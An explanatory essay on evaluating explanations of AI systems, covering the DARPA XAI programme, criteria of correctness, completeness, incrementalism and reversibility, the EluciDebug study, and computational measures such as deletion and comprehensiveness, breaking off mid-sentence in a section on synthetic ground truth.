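# What makes an explanation of an AI system good, and can it be judged without human participants?

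## What does it mean to call an explanation of an AI system good?

Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to explain to people why an AI system produced a certain output, or how the system works in general. Much of the need for it comes from machine learning, in which a program learns from examples how to make decisions. A bank that scores loan applicants with a short formula can show the formula to an applicant or a regulator. A neural network may predict better, but its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, and listing them would not explain an applicant's score.

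The US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme on explainable AI in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the intended user as someone who depends on a system's recommendations and has to decide what to do with them. One example is an intelligence analyst who receives a tip to investigate some activity and needs to know where the tip came from. The programme ran until 2021, according to XAITK, a website of tools for explainable AI.

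Many systems don't need explanations. Few people want reasons from a machine that sorts letters by postal code. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that the need arises when people cannot fully specify what they want from a system. For example, a bank can measure how often its model predicts defaults correctly, but it cannot list in advance every way the model might treat applicants unfairly, so somebody has to inspect the model's reasons for problems. An explanation that misreports those reasons is of little use for this, however well written it is.

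### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. For a refused loan, it might show that two missed payments counted strongly towards refusal, a low income counted weakly towards it, and ten years in one job counted against it. Researchers often use this kind of explanation. In a survey of 43 respondents in *Position* (2026), a paper calling for firmer foundations in the field, 55.8 per cent had used or studied feature attribution in the project they were asked about.

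An explanation can take the form of rules that state the conditions for a decision, such as refusing any applicant who missed more than one payment in the past year and whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income. Early AI systems reasoned in explicit logical steps and could print a trace of them, though Gunning and Aha note that such traces fell short of what users needed. Printing the rules a system runs on shows its actual mechanism, whereas rules that a second program has extracted from a neural network only approximate how the network works.

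A simpler stand-in model imitates the original, at least over some range of inputs, and people read the stand-in instead. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method of this kind called LIME. To explain why a classifier gave a message a certain label, LIME deletes words from the message at random, many times over, and records the classifier's output for each altered copy. It counts copies close to the original more heavily than distant ones, and then fits a short weighted list of words that reproduces the recorded outputs as well as possible. Formally, it looks for the stand-in $g$ that minimises

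$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the original model, $\pi_x$ defines the neighbourhood of the message $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces $f$ in that neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is. A computer can work out both terms without anybody looking at the explanation, so the method already contains a rough idea of what a good explanation is. (The result is also a feature attribution, since it gives each word a weight. The kinds overlap.)

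Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier got 94 per cent of unseen posts right. For one post, LIME's list of influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The classifier had learned to use "Posting" because of a coincidence in the training data, where the word appeared in 22 per cent of examples and 99 per cent of those were labelled atheism.

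Finally, a language model can write out reasons in ordinary sentences. In the survey in *Position*, 18.6 per cent of respondents had worked with explanations based on language models. A model that filters email might mark a message as fraud and add that the sender's address does not match the bank named in the text. The model generates this explanation as it generates any other text, so it may or may not match the computation that produced the label, even though it reads like a report of that computation.

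### One decision or the whole system

A rejected loan applicant wants an explanation of that one decision, while a regulator looking for discrimination needs to know what the model does across thousands of applications. Researchers call an explanation of one decision local and an explanation of the whole system global. Doshi-Velez and Kim use a rejected loan as their example of a local explanation.

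Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter a great deal to a model in general but hardly at all in a particular case, or the reverse, so an explanation that is true of one may not be true of the other. Suppose that income settles most applications at the bank, but the model refuses a well-paid applicant because of missed payments. "Income did not count against you" is then true of this applicant's case but badly misleading as a description of the model. A fully faithful global explanation would also be faithful locally, but Ribeiro and colleagues consider finding one that people can still understand an unsolved problem for complex models. Anyone who calls an explanation correct or complete therefore has to say what it is meant to explain.

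### Goodness, satisfaction and understanding

Calling an explanation good can mean that it meets some written standard, that users liked it, or that users learned something from it. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) gave each of these meanings a separate name and a separate way to measure it.

In their scheme, explanation goodness is a judgment made beforehand by looking at the explanation itself, without considering any particular user or task. The judge should be someone who did not help build the system, and assesses whether the builders are right to claim that their explanations are good. Explanation satisfaction is how well users feel they understand the system after receiving the explanation. Users report it by rating how far they agree with statements such as that the explanation has enough detail. Judges and users answer very similar questions,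 but judges answer them before users receive the explanation and users answer them afterward.

Understanding is harder to measure because it concerns the user's mental model, the picture of how the system works that they use to predict what it will do. Users have to show their understanding, for example by predicting the system's output on new cases, finding the mistakes in a faulty explanation, drawing a diagram, or explaining the system back to the researcher. Hoffman and colleagues illustrate the scoring by breaking an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control into ten concepts, seven relations between them and six complete propositions. They suggest counting how many of these appear in the user's explanation. But different tests can give different results, and Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what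 it would do.

An explanation can have almost any combination of these three qualities. Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant that "your credit history fell short of our standard". The applicant may find that clear and reasonable, but if the model actually based its decision on the applicant's address, the explanation is satisfying but false. A printout of every weight in a large model would be true, but almost nobody would learn anything from it. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, a reader can inspect each weight and still not see why the model made that prediction.

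LIME's list of header words is the more awkward case, because the explanation was correct and the classifier was at fault. A user might well mark the explanation down anyway for tracing a verdict about religion to the word "Posting". *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) stresses that people who see an unexpected explanation cannot confidently tell whether the explanation or the model is wrong, and that an explanation's technical correctness does not necessarily match its plausibility to humans. This is probably the best reason for wanting a measure of correctness that does not depend on users' reactions.

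There is also a practical reason to separate goodness from satisfaction, a category in which Dodge and Burnett (2020), in *Position*, include every measure taken from users, even prediction tests. They had worked on a study in which participants tried to predict an AI agent's next action at 14 decision points, about as many as fit into a two-hour session. Nearly everyone was right at some points, with or without an explanation, and nearly everyone was wrong at others. The agent had trained for 30,000 episodes, so participants saw only a small part of its behaviour. Dodge and Burnett argue that goodness can cover the full range of explanations a system can produce, but they concede that the field lacks the vocabulary to say how much better or worse a given design choice makes them.

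### The 2019 review and its definition

DARPA paid eleven teams to build explainable systems. It paid another team, led from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, to collect what psychology and philosophy had found out about explanation and draw from it criteria and measures that the builders could use. That team's work included a long literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), by Shane Mueller, Robert Hoffman, William Clancey, Abigail Emrey and Gary Klein. They set out to answer "What makes for a good explanation?" for AI systems, and the 2019 edition added a section on experiments in which people had used systems that explain themselves.

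That section contains the definition. Explanation goodness is the set of principles that guide the development of explanations and by which they can be "reasonably evaluated without relying on human participants". Mueller and colleagues name four such principles and leave the list open:

- correctness, or how truthfully an explanation describes what the system did
- completeness, or how much of what determined the system's behaviour it covers
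- incrementalism, the principle that users should see the small changes that each of their corrections makes to the system's reasoning
- reversibility, the principle that users can undo a correction and return the system to its earlier state

They add that most of the studies they examined had neither checked goodness in advance nor deliberately varied it.

The definition is hard to reconcile with other parts of the review. Mueller and colleagues also write that an explanation is an interaction between the material offered, what the learner already knows, the situation and the learner's goals, rather than a property of a text or diagram. Taken strictly, that would make it impossible to judge an explanation before anyone has received it.

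A later paper, *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), suggests a way to resolve this by separating properties that concern the fit between explanation and model, such as faithfulness (its word for correctness), from properties that concern the reader, such as how easy the explanation is to follow. Computation can usually measure the first kind, while the second is best measured from readers' responses. The division is not sharp, since a program can count the pieces of information in an explanation to estimate roughly whether it will overwhelm someone. How much each property matters depends on the situation. An engineer hunting for a fault needs a faithful explanation, whereas a layperson taking advice from a system may accept a less faithful one if it is shorter. On this reading, whether missed payments really drove the refusal has the same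 answer for every reader, but readers differ in whether that is what they most need to know.

In their account of DARPA's programme, Gunning and Aha wrote that automatic measurement would be convenient, but that the effectiveness of an explanation has to be assessed by how it aids human users. Their claim is only about effectiveness, and an explanation could meet every criterion of goodness without being effective.

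### Tests with experts, with lay people and with nobody

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of evaluating explanations by how much they ask of people.

| Their name for it | Who takes part | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts | They do their real work, or part of it, with the explanations |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | They do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one |
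| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A formal measure stands in for the quality of the explanation |

A researcher might test whether explanations help experts with real tasks, such as whether doctors diagnose better or a lawyer reviewing loan decisions finds more discrimination. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to include human-written explanations as a baseline. Simplified tasks cost less and allow more participants. People might choose the better of two explanations, predict the system's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for a refused loan to be approved.

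Functional evaluation scores explanations by computation, without human participants. It might count the features a model uses or measure how closely a stand-in model reproduces the original. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once experiments with humans had validated the type of model or measure in question, though they also allowed it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. For example, a low feature count is evidence of a good explanation only if someone has shown that short explanations serve people better.

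Researchers still use the division, and they rely heavily on functional evaluation, which needs no human participants. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that most evaluations of feature attributions have involved no people and that tests with experts on deployed tasks remain rare. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) likewise finds human evaluation underused. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications relevant to functional evaluation and grouped their measures into 41 families, but still called evaluation with humans the gold standard. According to *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), functional evaluation can assess only six of the twelve qualities on one list from the literature. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that the practice also assumes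 a better score means better human understanding.

### What "without human participants" rules out

A participant is a test subject whose ratings, answers or performance supply the data. An evaluation without participants still involves other people. A designer decides that explanations should be complete, a programmer chooses a formula to represent completeness, and an expert may read the explanations and judge them. XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, for example, is meant for researchers and domain experts.

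A loan officer who reads fifty explanations and marks those that contradict the bank's written lending rules is a judge. If the same officer uses the explanations to decide on applications while a researcher counts the errors, the officer is a participant. The judge has no obvious place in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, because the judge neither performs a task with the system nor computes a score. Goodness is therefore broader than functional evaluation, since it includes expert verdicts as well as numbers. It also carries the risk, which Dodge and Burnett emphasise, that designers will rely on their own assumptions about what users need.

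Some tests that run without participants still depend on human judgment. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a benchmark called ERASER, for which people marked in advance the words in a text that they considered evidence for an answer. A program then checks whether a feature attribution picks out the same words. The score measures agreement with human expectations, and the model may have relied on other words. Attribution methods with good functional scores often miss the words that people marked.

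What can a computation or an informed judge establish about an explanation before any user has worked with it? Is the answer the same for correctness and completeness as for incrementalism and reversibility?

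## Where do the four criteria come from, and what does each require?

The four criteria, that an explanation be correct, complete, incremental and reversible, probably come from a paper about a program that sorts email and learns from its users' corrections. The last two make more sense for that kind of software than for a letter explaining a refused loan. Such a letter can be correct and complete, but it is hard to see how it could be incremental or reversible, since it gives the applicant nothing to correct or undo.

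Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, describe an approach in which the system explains each prediction to the user and the user explains any correction back to the system. They give seven principles for it:

- be sound: do not explain the model as if it were simpler than it is
- be complete: do not leave out important information about the model
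- don't overwhelm: keep the explanation comprehensible and hold the user's attention
- be actionable: let the user correct the system by editing the explanation itself
- be reversible: let the user undo a correction easily
- always honour user feedback: make sure that corrections count, and go on counting
- show incremental changes: let the user see what each correction did, even when the effect is small

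Mueller and colleagues cite no source for their four words, so tracing them to this list is an inference. It rests partly on the wording, because soundness is another name for correctness and the other three words have obvious counterparts among the seven principles. The review's appendix also discusses the 2015 paper, treating reversibility as an aspect of explanatory debugging and quoting the paper's phrase "self-directed tinkering".

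The review's vocabulary is inconsistent, though. In another passage, Mueller and colleagues write that researchers want explanations to be "complete, logical, incremental, veridical", but their table of eight features of good explanations includes neither incrementalism nor reversibility. Soundness in that table means plausibility and internal consistency, so an explanation could be sound in this sense and still be false.

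Mueller and colleagues were interested in debugging by users because many AI systems continue to learn after their release. An explanation that was accurate last month may no longer be accurate today, so users need to follow how the system changes. The review also describes more ambitious options than an undo button. A user might return the system to an earlier state and rerun a case with one feature altered, or take a copy from before training, train it on different examples and compare the results.

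### An older list for expert systems

The demand for correctness long predates machine-learned email folders. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) lists nine requirements for explanations from expert systems, which are programs that solve problems in a specialist field by reasoning over stored knowledge of it. DARPA supported this work and later paid for the 2019 review.

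The first criterion on Moore and Paris's list is fidelity. Citing earlier work by Swartout, they say that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning if people are to trust it. They conclude that the program must build its explanations from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems. Suppose a programmer at a bank writes a stock sentence saying that the system refuses anyone with more than one missed payment. If a colleague later raises the limit to two and doesn't update the sentence, the sentence will be false.

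The list does not require completeness as such. The closest requirement is that the system should be able to draw on several kinds of knowledge, including definitions, facts about the field, problem-solving methods and a record of what the program did. Most of the other requirements concern conversation. The system should answer follow-up questions, offer a different explanation if the user did not understand, and take account of what the user already knows. One system built this way advised programmers on their code. It recommended replacing one command with a more general one, explained the difference, and defined a technical term because its record of the user showed that the term was new to that person.

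That programmer could ask for more explanation but could not correct the advisor's reasoning. Moore and Paris did want explanation components to adapt through experience with users, but this would change only how the system explains. Nothing on their list corresponds to incrementalism or reversibility.

### Why let users correct what they read?

In *Explanatory Debugging* (2010), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues complained that users can tell a spam filter that it was wrong but not why. They proposed a two-way exchange of explanations, which the seven principles later developed in more detail.

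One of their studies also shows why an explanation's correctness needs a separate check. The researchers gave nine students interview-style transcripts and told them that a computer had labelled each passage. In fact, a researcher had labelled the passages by hand, and the team had then changed 30 per cent of the labels at random to create errors. At first, almost all the students thought the computer looked for single keywords. After reading explanations of the labels, seven of the nine thought it also used relationships between passages, and five thought it used combinations of words. The students had revised their mental models to fit explanations of reasoning that no computer had carried out.

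The 2015 paper gives a reason for each principle, though some reasons have better support than others. For soundness, Kulesza and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with better mental models of a system also controlled it better. They add that in a 2013 experiment with a music recommender, people distrusted the least sound explanations and so were less likely to pay attention to them. To check soundness, they suggest comparing the explanation with the model's mathematics term by term and asking whether users can look further into any term that depends on others.

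The main reason for requiring completeness is that, in the same 2013 experiment, the people with the most complete explanations built the best mental models. The suggested check is a list of question types by Lim and Dey. An explanation is more complete if it covers more of them, such as why the system made a prediction, what information it can use, how it works, how certain it is, and what would happen if something changed. This check is easy to apply without participants, but it counts kinds of information, so an explanation could touch on every type and still omit most of the words that influenced a decision.

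Soundness and completeness both tend to make explanations longer, so the list includes a warning against overwhelming people. Kulesza and colleagues describe two ways of shortening an explanation. A designer can explain a neural network as if it were a decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no questions, but this reduces soundness because the explanation describes a different model. Or the designer can explain a model with 10,000 features by naming only the ten that best discriminate in each case, which reduces completeness. A third option is to simplify the model itself. In an earlier study by Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, users had struggled to work out which of many features to adjust.

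The principles about correction rest more on argument. Users ignore explanations when they see no benefit in reading them, so Kulesza and colleagues want users to be able to correct the system through the explanation itself. They also want the system to act on feedback, because a study of thermostats that learn from their owners found that people stopped giving feedback when it appeared to have no effect. Corrections should be reversible because they can make predictions worse. An undo function limits the damage and may encourage people to experiment and so to learn.

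For incremental changes, Kulesza and colleagues cite participants who claimed that they would attend to explanations only if doing so gave them more control over the system. A user who makes a correction and sees no effect has no reason to make another. They also expected people to build their mental models gradually, over many corrections, most of which would have only small effects. They call this their thesis, and it is reasonable, but they had no experiment comparing systems with and without visible changes.

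### How EluciDebug sorts a message

EluciDebug, the prototype built on these principles, looks like an email program with a folder for each topic. It learns from the messages already in the folders and predicts where the others belong. For the predictions it uses multinomial naive Bayes, a statistical method that treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. The probability that a message $d$ belongs in folder $c$ is

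$$\Pr(c \mid d) = \frac{\Pr(c)\,\Pr(d \mid c)}{\Pr(d)}$$

The term $\Pr(c)$ is the share of all filed messages that are in folder $c$, so a fuller folder starts with an advantage. $\Pr(d)$ is the same for every folder and has no effect on which one wins. The remaining term depends on the words:

$$\Pr(d \mid c) = \prod_n \Pr(w_n \mid c)^{f_n}$$

where $f_n$ is the number of times word $w_n$ occurs in the message. The program estimates the probability of each word from the messages in the folder:

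$$\Pr(w_n \mid c) = \frac{p_{nc} + F_{nc}}{\sum_{x=1}^{N} p_{xc} + \sum_{x=1}^{N} F_{xc}}$$

$F_{nc}$ is the number of times the word occurs in folder $c$, and $N$ is the number of different words in the vocabulary. The smoothing value $p_{nc}$, usually 1, stops a word that has never appeared in a folder from reducing that folder's probability to zero.

EluciDebug also uses the smoothing value to honour users' feedback. Its list of important words shows a bar for each word in each folder, and dragging a bar upward raises $p_{nc}$. The program then calculates as though the word had occurred in that folder more often than it has. A fixed value would have less and less effect as the user filed more messages and $F_{nc}$ grew, so the program rescales the user's value to keep it in proportion.

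The other principles shape what appears on the screen. For each message, a word cloud shows which words the program used. Larger words separate the folders more strongly, and each word's colour shows which folder it favours. Below the cloud, a bar graph compares folder sizes, and a further line explains how the program combines words and folder size into a degree of confidence. Green and red arrows mark numbers that have just gone up or down, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder has just changed. An undo button reverses any number of changes to the list of important words.

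### One message and four criteria

Take a small case with invented numbers. The vocabulary has ten words, and each folder contains 20 occurrences of them in total. The hockey folder holds 5 messages and the baseball folder 15. "Stanley" occurs three times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder, and every smoothing value is 1. The word probabilities are therefore

$$\Pr(\text{Stanley} \mid \text{hockey}) = \frac{1+3}{10+20} = \frac{4}{30} \qquad \Pr(\text{Stanley} \mid \text{baseball}) = \frac{1+0}{10+20} = \frac{1}{30}$$

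A new message arrives containing "Stanley" once and no other word from the vocabulary. The word favours hockey by 4 to 1, which on its own would make hockey 80 per cent probable. But baseball has three times as many messages, and the program takes that into account:

$$\frac{4}{30} \times \frac{5}{20} \;:\; \frac{1}{30} \times \frac{15}{20} \;=\; 4 : 3$$

Hockey still wins, but with a probability of 4/7, or 57 per cent.

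Correctness requires everything the explanation states to be true of this calculation. "The word 'Stanley' favours hockey by 4 to 1" passes, but "The program is 80 per cent sure" fails. "Messages containing 'Stanley' always go to hockey" also fails. That rule happens to give the right folder here, but if the baseball folder held 25 messages with the same word counts, the probability of hockey would drop to 44 per cent and the program would choose baseball.

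An explanation that names only the word is correct but incomplete, because it omits the folder sizes, which moved the probability from 80 to 57 per cent. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) makes the same distinction, treating omitted detail as a loss of completeness rather than fidelity, as long as what remains is true of the model.

*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) sets a strict standard for completeness, requiring an explanation to provide enough information to compute the output from the input. For this one message, the 4-to-1 ratio and the two folder sizes are enough to calculate the 57 per cent. To predict what the program will do with other messages, a user would need the figures for all ten words. Kulesza and colleagues ask for still more, including where the information came from and how likely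 the prediction is to be right.

Not everyone treats correctness and completeness as separate criteria. The 2020 survey makes them two parts of fidelity, and Dembinsky and colleagues merge them into a single criterion because they think the two cannot be meaningfully separated. In the email example, "This went to hockey because of the word 'Stanley'" is true if read as naming one influence but false if read as naming the only one, so the same omission can count against either criterion. But a designer fixes a false percentage by changing it and a missing folder size by adding it, which is a good practical reason to score the two separately.

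Now suppose the user decides that "Stanley" should count for more and raises its hockey smoothing value from 1 to 3. The word's probability in the hockey folder becomes

$$\frac{3+3}{12+20} = \frac{6}{32}$$

because the smoothing values now add up to 12. The probability of hockey for the new message rises from 57 to 65 per cent. The message was in the hockey folder before the correction and stays there, so a user who could see only the folder would think that nothing had happened. Incrementalism requires the program to show the rise.

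It also requires attention to how a correction affects other messages. Raising the value for "Stanley" makes every other hockey word slightly less probable, because the denominator grows from 30 to 32. If a second message's only vocabulary word is "player", which has occurred twice in each folder, its probability of being about hockey falls from 25 to 24 per cent, although the user's correction had nothing to do with it. EluciDebug gives a confidence figure for every message and marks each rise or fall, so users can find these side effects.

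If the user then changes their mind, reversibility requires that undoing the correction return the first message to 57 per cent and the second to 25. That is simple here, because restoring the old smoothing value restores every number that depended on it. It is harder if the user has since filed another hockey message. The folder then holds six messages, so undoing only the change to "Stanley" will not generally bring back 57 per cent. Anyone judging whether a system is reversible has to specify whether undoing should remove only that correction and keep later work, or restore everything exactly as it was.

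### What happened when people used it

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no experience of programming or machine learning. Forty used EluciDebug. The other 37, the control group, used a version without explanations or any way to add, remove or adjust words, so they could improve the program only by filing messages. Everyone started with five hockey messages and five baseball messages already filed and 1,185 unfiled ones, and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

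EluciDebug users filed 47 messages on average, against 182 in the control group. They spent much of their effort on the vocabulary, adding an average of 34.5 words and removing 7.4 of the program's original ten. By the end, their classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the control group. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines two measures, the share of messages put in a folder that belong there and the share of messages belonging in that folder that the program finds.) Each action by an EluciDebug user also improved the classifier about twice as much as an action by a control user.

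Afterward the researchers tested each participant's mental model of the software. Participants saw three short messages about swimming and tennis, were told the software had been trained only on these, and then said how it would classify twelve new messages and why. The classification of each new message depended on a single factor: an obvious word, a subtle word with no natural connection to the topic, or the relative size of the folders. A researcher who did not know each participant's group scored only the reasons.

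| What decided the message | Maximum | Control group | EluciDebug users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious words | 8 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Subtle words | 8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Folder sizes | 8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Total | 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

(The published scores for the control group add up to 10.1 rather than 10.4.)

About three quarters of the advantage came from subtle words. During the test, the EluciDebug users had a list of important words, similar to the one in the program, so they could look up a subtle word instead of remembering how the classifier treated such words. The control group had no list. Some of this difference therefore probably comes from having an explanation available, which is useful but is not the same as having learned how the system works.

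The result for folder size matters more for the four criteria. EluciDebug explained the role of folder size with a bar graph and a line of text for every message, as completeness required. But its users scored only 1.8 out of 8 on the questions about folder size, and the difference from the control group could have been due to chance ($p = .099$). Most people in both groups got none of these questions right. Kulesza and colleagues could not tell whether the display had failed to convey the point or people had not looked at it. A judge checking EluciDebug for completeness before the experiment would have correctly found that it explained folder size.

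The experiment also shows a drawback of simplifying the model to avoid information overload. EluciDebug started with ten words because increasing the number to 50 had not improved F1 in tests before the study. After the study, Kulesza and colleagues recalculated everyone's classifier using every word in the filed messages. The control group's average F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.94, while that of the EluciDebug users rose only from 0.85 to 0.87. With 182 filed messages to learn from, a classifier could benefit from a large vocabulary, but few people would want to read an explanation that listed all of it. The control group's advantage came from the amount of filing, since the group was never ahead when Kulesza and colleagues compared the two after equal numbers of actions.

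The experiment did not test any principle separately. The control group had no explanations and could not correct individual words, so it also had no changes to the word list to undo. The better scores might come from the correctness of the explanations, their completeness, the ability to edit words, or some combination. One of the seven principles may even have had no effect or made the results worse. Kulesza and colleagues suspected that explanations would frustrate people who had no way to correct the system, but testing that would have required a third group with explanations and no means of correction.

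### Content and interaction

The email example also shows that the four criteria apply to different things. Correctness and completeness describe what an explanation contains. A judge who has one explanation and the numbers inside the classifier can check whether "4 to 1" is right and whether the folder sizes are missing, without using the program. The judge could do the same for a feature attribution or a letter about a loan.

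Incrementalism and reversibility describe the interaction around the explanation. To check either one, a person or a program that simulates a user has to make a correction in the running system and observe what follows. Incrementalism has some connection with the explanation's content, since a notice such as "Confidence increased by 8%" is a statement about the system and can be true or false. Reversibility has almost none, since EluciDebug's undo button would work just as well if the program never explained anything.

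## Can correctness be measured without people?

A judge can check EluciDebug's explanations directly against its arithmetic, but cannot do this for a neural network. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that comparing explanations with a true one would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, which is what people wanted the explanation to tell them. However, researchers can run the model on as many altered inputs as they like and check whether it behaves as the explanation implies. Most measures of correctness use some version of this test.

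### Explanations as predictions about behaviour

*Correct Explanations and How to Define Them* (Singh, Cyras and colleagues, 2025) formally defines correctness through two properties, soundness and completeness. An explanation method is sound if the model behaves as the explanations describe, and complete if it can explain the model's output on any input. The paper defines both properties for feature attributions, rules and counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. It also gives at least one numerical measure of each property for each form of explanation.

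Suppose a method tries to explain each of 1,000 loan refusals by identifying a change that would have led to approval. It proposes a change for 900 of them, and rerunning the model with those changes produces 720 approvals. On the simplest scoring, the method's completeness is 900/1,000, or 90 per cent, and its soundness is 720/900, or 80 per cent.

Singh and colleagues use "soundness" for what Mueller and colleagues call correctness, but the two groups mean different things by completeness. A method that gave a one-word reason for every refusal would be complete for Singh and colleagues, even though it left out most of what determined each refusal. Their account also deals only with inputs and outputs, so an explanation that predicts the model's behaviour perfectly counts as correct even if the computation inside is quite different from the one it describes.

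Counterfactuals are the easiest explanations to test because checking each one takes only one extra run of the model. According to DFKI, the German research centre where Dembinsky and colleagues work, most researchers report the share of counterfactuals that produce the claimed output. Rules are harder to test because each one covers everyone who meets its conditions. An application form with only twenty yes-or-no questions can be filled in more than a million ways. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) calls checking all possible inputs intractable, and reports that rules from two established methods, Anchor and MinSetCover, often have exceptions among those inputs. A rule with no exceptions in the bank's records may therefore have many among other possible applicants.

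Correctness is even harder to measure for feature attributions. If an explanation gives missed payments a score of 0.4, it is not obvious what the model would have to do for that score to be true. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) describes a general trade-off in which attribution methods cover more cases than counterfactual methods but are less sound. Most work on measuring correctness has gone into finding a test for attribution scores.

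### Hiding the features that are supposed to matter

If missed payments drove a refusal, hiding them from the model should make refusal less likely. The deletion measure builds on this. A program ranks the features by their scores in the explanation, hides the top one, records the model's output, hides the next one as well, and continues until none are left. The score is the average output along the way:

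$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} f\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

where $f$ is the model's probability of refusal, $K$ is the number of features and $x^{(k)}$ is the application with the top $k$ features hidden. A low score is good, because it means that the output fell early. Here are two explanations of the same refusal, with invented numbers:

| Order of importance in the explanation | None hidden | One | Two | Three | Average |
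|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, debts, income | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Income, debts, missed payments | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The first explanation does better. Insertion works in the opposite direction, starting with all features hidden and restoring them in the same order, so a higher average is better. Here the first explanation scores 0.69 and the second 0.51.

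The weak point of this test is how it hides a feature. A loan model needs a number for income, so the program has to replace the real one with another. *CID* (2025), which introduces a method for scoring features and compares it with LIME and others, uses the average value. But if an applicant already earns the average, the replacement changes nothing, however much the model relied on income. Using zero instead creates an applicant with no income and a large mortgage, and a model that wasn't trained on such applicants may give almost any output. The drop in the output then reflects both how unusual the input is and how important the feature is.

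*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* lists sensitivity to the way features are altered among the known limitations of these measures. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 studies in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* and warn that results for tabular data often change with the settings of the test. A score may therefore reflect how the test was set up rather than how correct the explanation is.

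One response is to retrain the model. The researcher hides the top-ranked features in every training example, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how much accuracy has dropped:

$$\text{drop} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{original}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{retrained}}$$

Suppose the original model is right 90 per cent of the time. Accuracy falls to 74 per cent after retraining without the features that an explanation method ranks highest, but only to 88 per cent after retraining without the same number of random features. The larger drop shows that the method has found features that carry real information. Because the new model was trained on incomplete applications, they are no longer unusual inputs. However, it is a different model from the original. If a record of debt collection carries much the same information as missed payments, the new model will learn to use that record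 instead, and accuracy will hardly fall even though the original model relied on missed payments. Retraining therefore shows which information is hard to replace in the data, which can differ from the information the original model used.

There is a further problem when one reason would have been enough. Two related measures, which *CID* also uses, make it visible. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when the named features $r$ disappear, and sufficiency is the fall when only they remain:

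$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Comprehensiveness should be large and sufficiency small. Suppose a model gives a 0.90 probability of refusal to any applicant with missed payments or high debts, and 0.30 to all others. One applicant has both.

| Features the explanation names | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.00 | 0.00 |
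| Missed payments and debts | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Every feature on the form | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The first explanation is true but incomplete. Missed payments alone would have led to refusal, but the explanation gets the worst possible comprehensiveness score because the debts keep the output at 0.90. The last explanation is useless but scores as well as the second, which is why researchers usually fix the number of features an explanation may name. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* notes that widely used measures of this kind blend correctness with completeness and compactness, and that different versions can give conflicting results. They conflict in this example because the first two explanations get the same sufficiency score but are as far apart as possible on comprehensiveness.

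Haufe and colleagues raise a different objection in *Position*, a 2024 paper on formal definitions of correctness. They argue that popular measures of faithfulness encourage methods that credit features unrelated to what the model predicts. For example, a model that detects fever might use a thermometer that reads too high in warm rooms, and subtract a correction based on room temperature. Room temperature has nothing to do with whether the patient is ill, but changing it changes the output, so explanations that mention it score better on deletion. Haufe and colleagues see this as a serious limit on what people can learn about the data from such explanations. But "it used the room temperature" is a correct report of what the model did, and the measure goes wrong only when someone reads the explanation as a statement about fevers.

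Deletion provides fairly limited evidence of which features a model used. If the output falls sharply under several ways of hiding a feature, the model very probably used that feature. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that the model didn't use it, because another feature may have been enough by itself.

### Comparing with a known answer

Researchers can avoid hiding anything if they know the right answer in advance, and they can know it if they made the data themselves. Suppose a researcher generates series of 100 sensor readings and puts a bump at readings 41 to 60 in every series of class A. A network learns to recognise class A. An explanation method then highlights readings 46 to 70 as the reason for one of its outputs. Writing $H$ for the highlighted readings and $T$ for the true ones, 15 readings are in both, and the usual scores are

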